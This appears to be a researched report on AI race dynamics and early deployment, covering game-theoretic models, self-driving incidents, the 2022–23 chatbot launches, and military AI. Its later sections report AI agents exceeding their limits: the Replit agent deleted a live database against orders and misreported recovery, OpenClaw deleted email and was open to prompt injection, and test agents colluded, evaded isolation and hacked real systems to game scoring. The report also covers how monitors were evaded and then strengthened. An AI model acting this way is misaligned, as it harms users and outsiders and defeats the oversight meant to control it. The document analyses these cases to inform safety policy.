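Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best combination of skill and speed always wins. Research usually involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a two-team version of the model. Their key variable is decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. If k is a team's skill minus its safety, then

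**team 1's chance of winning = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))**

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. If team 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing each side's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader has little need to, but they cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends mostly on decisiveness (m). In the main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. At the crossover, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time,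 so the outcome still depends largely on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of a large missile arsenal that it didn't have. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and reliable information might have prevented the rush. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases support the claim that countries hurry when they feel behind. They are weaker evidence that countries neglect safety, which Emery-Xu and colleagues don't measure separately.

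The result complicates the case for openness about AI. Publishing test results helps outsiders study a model's flaws, but it also lets competitors see how close they are. If luck still matters a lot in AI research, openness should reduce risk on balance. Near the end of a race, when every company knows what remains to be done, openness might increase it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each team benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. When teams don't know their skill and enmity is 0.9, they choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless they were already at the maximum. This version probably fits AI better, since a company can cause an accident while testing a model that never reaches the market.

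### The laggard's gamble

In the racing models so far, each team makes one decision about safety. Real developers can also wait until they understand a system better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when they will. Two states compete over a risky technology, and the game goes as follows:

1. Each side has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. At the end of every turn, each side below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level.
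2. Each side either waits or deploys a version of the technology, up to the limit of its knowledge. A more powerful version is more likely to win. A less powerful version is safer, because the side that deploys it understands it better.
3. One side wins, or one side causes a disaster that hurts both, or nothing decisive happens and the game continues.

A side at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, which is the reason to wait. Each side values winning at 0, losing at −e and a disaster at −1, where e is again enmity. Because e is less than 1, both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

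A simplified calculation shows when a laggard at level 1 will deploy despite the risk if its rival is at level 2. It assumes the laggard is sure to lose if it waits or if its deployment isn't decisive. Suppose deploying now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

| Laggard | Chance of winning by deploying now | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
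| Capable, with a hated rival | 40% | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.50 | deploy |
| Capable, with a moderate rival | 40% | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.15 | wait |
| Distant, with a hated rival | 1% | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.81 | wait |

Deploying gives the capable laggard a real chance to avoid an outcome it hates. If its rival were moderate, it would be risking a disaster to avoid a small loss. The distant laggard hates losing just as much, but deploying would hardly improve its chances and would add a risk of disaster. In the full game, the laggard might also catch up by waiting, which makes waiting more attractive than it appears in the table, but Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern.

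A capable laggard may also push the leader to deploy a riskier version than it otherwise would. A disaster caused by the laggard would hurt both sides, so the leader may want to end the race before that can happen.

So when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that close races are the most dangerous when everyone's skill is public. The difference is in what catching up means. In their model, a second-placed team that gains skill threatens the leader more and learns nothing about safety. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, a side that moves up a level can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so it no longer has to gamble. For AI, the answer depends on whether the knowledge that lets a company catch up also makes its systems easier to control. Copying a competitor's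 model would help a laggard's performance much more than its understanding. (The game also produces risk compensation, which *Does making AI more reliable make it safer?* covers.)

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the experiment with language models as players, describes the rules. Two companies compete for a final prize over an average of nine rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each. Unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the other company does, but each unsafe choice adds to that company's risk of a setback.

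Each company's best choice depends on the risk of a setback. Assume that each can only be always safe or always unsafe. If a company that is always unsafe has less than a 51.5% chance of a setback, both will choose to be unsafe. If the chance is above 92.1%, both will choose to be safe. Between those figures, either outcome is stable, so each company should be safe if it expects the other to be. Trust between rivals could therefore matter a great deal, even if the rewards and risks stay the same.

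The setback in this experiment hurts only the company that took the risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that their main results hold when a disaster harms only the side that causes it. So competition alone can make people accept risks to themselves that they would otherwise refuse. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets in the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

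### Private gain and shared harm

Because of externalities, even a company with no rivals and perfect information may deploy a harmful system. Suppose an unreliable agent will earn its owner $10 million and do $30 million of damage, and the owner has to pay for a fifth of the damage. The owner makes $4 million and everyone else loses $24 million. More study would not change the owner's decision, because the owner already knows about the damage.

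Self-interest and misjudgement can also combine. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that a selfish actor can go wrong in two ways. Its interests may differ from the common good, and it may overestimate how much it stands to gain. The company most likely to launch a bad product is therefore one that bears little of the damage and overestimates its profits.

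When a disaster would hurt everyone equally, competition can make its size irrelevant to the decision to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this for a race to build artificial general intelligence. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't, and either deployment has a 10% chance of a disaster costing each company $1 billion. The company faces an expected loss of $100 million whichever deploys first, so its decision depends only on whether it would make more profit by being first or second. This would still be true if a disaster cost each company $10 billion. A government that could stop both companies would take the full loss into account.

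A greater danger can even make a company deploy sooner. If it thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance, deploying first saves it $50 million in expected losses when a disaster costs $1 billion, and $500 million when it costs $10 billion. Every company in a race can believe it is the safest, though at most one of them can be right.

This reasoning fails if the rival would have waited, so it matters whether beliefs about rivals are true. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that American politicians and executives now talk of a race with China, and quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to do so. If so, some American developers are accepting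 risks to beat a competitor that might have been willing to go slower.

A company may also hurry because it cares more about profits now than profits later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this impatience from the contest for the prize and from the harm to others. A merger of all the leading companies, for instance, would end the contest but not the impatience. Competitors can sometimes slow down without a merger or a government, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) (*Under what conditions is caution favoured?*).

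### Why recklessness may not win

The racing models do not include customers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions only slow a team down, and the first team to finish wins whether or not anyone trusts its product. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety just to make AI that works in the real world.

Adding customers to the model can make disaster much less likely, even if they only partly make up for what a team loses by taking precautions. Suppose buyers' preference for dependable products makes up for half of that loss, so that a team competes on c − 0.5s instead of c − s. With five teams that don't know anyone's skill, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If the preference makes up for 60% of the loss or more, every team chooses complete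 safety.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model to study when unsafe developers take over. In it, developers copy whichever strategy has been more successful, and unsafe ones work faster but may suffer a setback or get caught. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is close, they take over unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%. Everyone would be better off with safe development once that chance is above 33%, so competition leads to a bad result when the chance is between 33% and about 78%.

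In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues find that safe developers then do better than unsafe ones even when the chance of a setback is 60%, a level at which unsafe developers win a short race. Waymo and Cruise fit this pattern, as their business has taken many years to develop. How long a company expects the race to last can therefore also affect its behaviour. A company that thinks superintelligence is two years away will value a good reputation less than one that expects to sell ordinary software for decades.

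Customers can punish only the failures they notice, as the case of Epic's sepsis tool showed. A shop will soon drop an agent that forgets the bread order, but it can't easily tell whether a model has a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone make a weapon. Companies may therefore compete hard on everyday reliability while neglecting the risk of rare disasters.

Buyers also have no say over internal deployment. The model in which safety only slows developers down may therefore be fairly accurate for a company that hopes to win by automating its research with AI, even if it is a poor fit for one that sells agents to hospitals.

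## What happened when unpredictable systems were deployed early?

A serious failure has usually made the company responsible more careful, at least for a few weeks, but it has seldom slowed competitors for long. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, companies that had been holding back their own chatbots released them within months, although the chatbots still made obvious mistakes.

### Uber's fatal crash

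On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

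1. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
2. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, normal braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in this situation and relied on the operator to act.
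3. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.
4. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. Police later found that a driver could see a similarly dressed person near the spot from 637 feet away, a distance that takes nearly ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

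Uber paid people to watch the road because it knew its software was unreliable, but it weakened this safeguard in autumn 2017. Each car had previously carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. In the formula for expected harm, this increased the number of uses and probably the chance of a failure per use. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

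There had been warnings before the fatal crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but in one an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona had collected no safety data from the companies testing there. Uber had moved cars to the state in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit.

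Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Toyota and Nvidia also suspended their road tests temporarily. Uber resumed testing after nine months, but as late as November 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It sold its self-driving division in December 2020.

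### Cruise's lost permits

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a rarer kind of failure ended its business. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane after a collision is usually sensible, but Cruise's software applied that rule in a situation where it was disastrous.

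Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' performance and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Hull and Welch (2023) report in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that the company stopped its driverless cars everywhere within days.

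Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false record of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That was very little compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits cost much more, because Cruise could no longer sell rides in its main market. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

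### Waymo's slow start and Tesla's fast one

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, tested for much longer before it sold rides. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it got a commercial driverless permit there. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, during which its cars had two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police.

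Waymo's mileage then doubled about every five months, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (about 185 instead of about 1,026) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The service operates in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and provided 1.53 million rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

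Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but they have some outside support. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and included a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that Waymo has to report crashes to federal authorities. However, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to show how Waymo compares with human drivers on fatal crashes alone. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles.

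Tesla did much less formal testing. According to EVXL, it had logged 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016. But it had sold driver-assistance software to motorists for years, which gave it a lot of data from cars with a driver in charge. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene.

Tesla's early robotaxi results were poor. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that the rate was about one crash per 57,000 miles by February 2026. If human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including crashes they don't report, Tesla's robotaxis crashed 3.5 times as often, even with someone on board to help. The comparison is rough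 because Tesla's count includes bumps at 1 or 2 mph that many drivers would never tell anyone about.

Later results look better for serious crashes. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news report on Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, says the fleet had covered 5 million kilometres by 18 October without an injury or an airbag deployment. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused nine injuries over that distance. If that estimate is fair and injuries occur independently, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance (e⁻⁹) of causing none. But Jacobs mentions a minor injury in July 2025, so Tesla's total probably leaves out the early months.

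Smaller crashes have continued. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, a Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) interprets the latest federal data as showing that robotaxi crashes are growing faster than miles driven.

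| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous test miles in California | over 13 million before its commercial driverless permit | 562 from 2016 to early 2026 |
| Robotaxi miles | 270 million by June 2026 | about 3 million by October 2026 |
| Injuries, by the company's own account | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | none, against nine expected |
| Driverless vehicles on the Texas register, 17 November 2026 | 1,321 | 1,507 |

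The last row is surprising because Tesla had only 42 vehicles on the register in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had passed Waymo by 17 November, but warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a careful company beating a careless one fits Waymo and Cruise well. Tesla makes it less convincing, because it now has the larger registered fleet in Texas despite far less formal testing. But Tesla has driven only about 1% of Waymo's distance, so it's too early to say which approach will win.

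In Texas, Tesla's cars can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In California, Jacobs reports, state rules still required its ride service to use human drivers in early 2026. The company and its technology are the same in both states, so the rules most likely explain the difference.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on buses in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes one car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

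Waymo updated its software in November and in December formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant correcting their software, not taking them off the road. The violations continued, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The district had asked Waymo not to operate while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

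Waymo defended itself by pointing out that none of the violations had led to a collision and that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 a year. But that doesn't mean Waymo's cars were safer around buses. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so two dozen violations in half a school year is roughly one for every eight cars, while 10,000 a year in a city of about a million people is one for every hundred residents. A robotaxi drives several times as far as a private car, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

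On 23 January a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model may be right about braking, but a careful driver might have been going slower outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in such places.

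Waymo had good reason not to stop its whole service. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and by its own figures human drivers would have had about 155 more injury crashes over that distance. Pausing the fleet for three months could therefore have hurt more people than it protected. But the school district asked only for a pause of a few hours on school days in one city, which would have given up a tiny part of that benefit.

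### The chatbots of 2022 and 2023

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 and kept it largely internal for more than a year. It worried about false and offensive answers, which would have hurt its reputation with people who relied on its search engine. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and also decided not to release it. OpenAI had no search business to protect, and on 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later, by one widely quoted estimate.

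Microsoft followed on 7 February 2023 with a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model and known internally as Sydney. In long conversations, Sydney insulted and threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns. In the Princeton study's terms, this was a failure of robustness.

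Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and within a week it began raising the limit. The limit was an easy fix for an embarrassing problem, and Microsoft had little reason to take the chatbot down. Within days, public use had also exposed a weakness that Microsoft's own testing had missed.

Google had a much more expensive failure. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and an advertisement showed Bard making a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March, so costly mistakes don't always make companies cautious. Investors may have been less upset by the mistake than by the sign that Google was behind, in which case the fall in its share price was a reason to hurry.

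Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, both companies that had held back were offering chatbots. This fits one step in the argument from careless deployment, that careful companies lower their standards to keep up. It is less clear that much harm followed, and the Knight essay describes the early chatbots' uses as fortunately not very consequential.

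Regulators did act once, when Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority had no specific power over unreliable chatbots and used privacy law instead, so it obtained privacy measures.

The Knight essay contrasts software that can learn quickly from its own mistakes with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each stage. Chatbot developers had no such limit, so they could release a flawed product to millions of people, see what went wrong and change it the same week. Early release may have been a reasonable way to improve chatbots, but it got companies into a habit that is riskier with agents that can act.

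### Replit and OpenClaw

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose AI writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

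Replit's chief executive apologised in public. The company separated the databases agents use for development from the ones customers depend on, and added a mode in which an agent can plan but not make changes. Pan and colleagues found similar restrictions among developers who had got unreliable agents into production. In September Replit raised $250 million from investors and launched a new agent that could work unsupervised for up to 200 minutes, so it had not become more cautious about autonomy in general. Letting agents run for longer is defensible if the separation works, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

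OpenClaw was harder to restrain. It is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can read email, change files and run commands. It suddenly became popular in late January 2026, and more than 100,000 people soon bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

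Security researchers warned almost immediately that a stranger could hijack OpenClaw by hiding instructions in an email or web page. They also found hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public library. OpenClaw's documentation included a warning that no setup was perfectly secure. In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to ask first. She messaged it from her phone to stop, and eventually had to run to her computer. OpenClaw had lost her instruction when it condensed a conversation that was too long for its context window, much as Mona lost track of its bread orders.

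Some organisations acted on the warnings. Several technology companies told employees not to use OpenClaw at work, and in March the Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in government agencies and state-owned companies. Yet some Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to businesses that built on it. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project continued as open-source software.

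Anyone can download OpenClaw and decide for themselves whether to deploy it, so the unilateralist's curse applies especially strongly. A regulator could suspend Cruise with a single letter, but can't do the same to software on thousands of private computers. Users bear much of the risk themselves, which should make them careful, but this doesn't help the people whose private messages are in a user's inbox or the employer whose files are on the same machine.

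### Test agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. METR found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

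Anthropic's September 2026 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it wasn't, and was willing to do harm to finish its task. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies*.

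These failures differ from a missed bread order because the agents were good at what they were doing. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, described their behaviour as misalignment in which they sought a high score rather than carrying out a long-term plan. The unreliable part was the isolation that the companies had built around them. The failures also harmed outsiders before any customer could refuse the product, so caution among buyers could not have prevented the harm.

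Both companies then paused. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan describes the controls they added:

- OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model automatically if they haven't resolved the alert in that time.
- Anthropic's monitoring blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.
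- Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 of them in all.

The first round of fixes was incomplete. METR's October 2026 *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. It also reports that the company had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies had named this stage as a source of the problem. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such training of its most capable models.

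OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was a much smaller lapse than the attack on Hugging Face, so the company seems to have lowered its threshold for stopping. Its November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* says frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

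The pauses were short compared with the speed of progress. OpenAI's two came to about 25 days. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, and if the pauses had delayed all of that progress, OpenAI's models would be able to finish tasks about 15% shorter than they otherwise could. The true effect is probably smaller, since the August pause covered only some training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. (*Under what conditions is caution favoured?* discusses the calls for coordinated pacing that the incidents prompted.)

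California didn't sue OpenAI until 16 November, after both pauses. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* reports the allegation that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, though fear of being sued might have.

### When failure leads to caution

Companies became more careful when people could see the failure, tell which company was responsible, and penalize it. A regulator that could withdraw permission to deploy made this caution last longer.

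| Failure | Visible and clearly the deployer's? | Could a regulator withdraw permission? | What the deployer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | yes | yes, and Arizona did | stopped for nine months, then tested at low speed |
| Cruise, 2023 | yes, despite a false record | yes, and California did | grounded its fleet and never recovered |
| Waymo's school bus violations, 2025–26 | yes | yes, but none did | changed its software and kept expanding |
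| Tesla's robotaxi crashes, 2025–26 | partly | yes, with stricter rules in California | expanded in Texas |
| Bing, 2023 | yes | no permit needed | shortened conversations, then relaxed the limit |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | yes | no permit needed | released it six weeks later |
| Replit, 2025 | yes | no permit needed | fenced off live data, then gave agents more autonomy |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | visible, but spread over many users | no permit needed | kept spreading |
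| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2026 | yes | no permit needed | paused for weeks and added monitoring |

A rival explanation is that companies may stop when the harm is bad enough. Uber's car killed someone and Cruise's badly injured someone, while Waymo's cars passed buses without hitting a child. Tesla is evidence against this, because it still sells its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, despite deaths in cars that were using them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds to the list of these deaths, and Motorhead finds 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Tesla's own reports for January to September 2026. The driver is legally in charge, so Tesla can blame the driver. Uber's operator was distracted too, but she was Uber's employee and the car was Uber's. Hill and Parkinson also note that redactions in the federal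 records limit what the public can learn.

Google is the clearest exception to the pattern. Bard's mistake was public, and Alphabet's shareholders lost a great deal of money. Google hurried because it thought waiting would cost even more. The risk of failure therefore slows deployment only when a company expects failure to cost more than falling behind, which is less likely in a close race. Requiring a permit changes that comparison, because a company without one can't win the market by being early.

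OpenAI and Anthropic are more encouraging exceptions, because they paused even though no regulator could have withdrawn a permit for training. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to seem more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. Their own staff were also worried. It helped that the two companies paused at around the same time, so each had less to lose. It's uncertain whether either would pause alone or for months.

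Waymo had a different reason to keep operating. Its overall record was good enough that stopping would probably have caused more injuries, and the school district could only make requests. A strong average record can make a company less willing to fix a particular weakness, even when a narrow restriction would burden it very little.

Competitors usually learned less than the company that failed. Toyota and Nvidia paused after Uber's crash, but Waymo kept expanding after Cruise lost its permits, and Tesla launched its robotaxis less than two years later with far less formal testing on record. Waymo could reasonably say that its cars were safer than Cruise's. But any company can tell itself that it is safer than a rival that had an accident, which is one reason to doubt that small accidents will reliably prevent large ones (*Does making AI more reliable make it safer?*).

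These are also the cases that became famous, so they make failure look more instructive than it is. Cruise gave investigators a false record and was caught. If other companies have hidden their failures, outsiders learned nothing from those failures, and the companies had little reason to slow down.

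## Does unreliability restrain military use of AI?

No regulator can take away an army's permission to use AI the way California took away Cruise's, so restraint has to come from the armed forces, their governments or their suppliers. So far, unreliability has limited what armed forces let AI decide more than whether they use it. For example, the US military has confirmed using AI tools in its war with Iran but says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026). Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, because a single mistake could kill millions and every nuclear power watches what its rivals do.

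### Slow adoption and premature adoption

Computers have helped run nuclear forces since the Cold War, mostly with rule-based AI, which follows rules its developers wrote in advance. This software detects a missile launch from sensor data and passes the warning to human operators, who check it. Machine learning instead finds statistical patterns in data. It can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but its mistakes are harder to foresee and explain.

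SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists unreliable output among the factors that could limit or slow the adoption of advanced AI in nuclear forces. The others are vulnerability to cyberattack, poor data, inadequate hardware and a weak industrial base. It gives evidence from three nuclear powers that unreliability is a real concern:

- In the United States, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's principles.
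- Researchers at Russia's defence ministry describe AI's lack of transparency, robustness and controllability as a major constraint on its use in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate land-based nuclear missiles.
- Chinese defence experts call their country's inability to build trustworthy systems a roadblock to military AI.

These are public statements about programmes that governments keep largely secret, and researchers who complain about immature technology may be seeking more funding. Still, the worry about reliability is well founded. A warning system that raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 has about a 31% chance of raising at least one within ten years (1 − 0.9999^3650). That is far more dependable than most office tools, but a false alarm every few decades could be intolerable if leaders had only minutes to respond.

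Four years earlier, in 2020, SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* warned that if states adopted AI prematurely, nuclear weapons and related systems could fail or be misused in ways that turn a crisis into a nuclear war. It also found that competition in military AI could damage relations between nuclear powers before any of them had a nuclear application ready to use.

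The findings from 2020 and 2024 are compatible, because unreliability can slow adoption in most states and make it more dangerous in the few that go ahead. Slower adoption on average might be enough to reduce total harm from AI in offices, but the average matters less with nuclear weapons, because one state's mistake could start a war that involves all the others.

SIPRI's researchers differ on whether adoption is inevitable. In 2020 Vincent Boulanin, the lead author, said the question was "not if, but when, how and by whom" states would use recent advances in AI for nuclear purposes. In the 2024 paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh says it is not inevitable that armed forces will integrate advanced AI. If Boulanin is right, unreliability can only delay the danger.

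### The break-in period

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, researchers at the RAND Corporation, held three workshops in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a break-in period for new military capabilities, in which the risk is highest just after a capability arrives and falls as people gain experience with it. One danger they discuss is that a state might rely on an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis before it understands the adviser's limits.

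To see when waiting helps, suppose a state faces one serious crisis a year, and a new AI adviser misreads 10% of crises in its first year of use. Each year of experience halves that rate.

| How the state introduces the adviser | Misreading rate in the first year of real use | Expected misreadings in the first five years of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on it at once | 10% | 0.19 |
| Postpones it for two years and does nothing | 10% | 0.19 |
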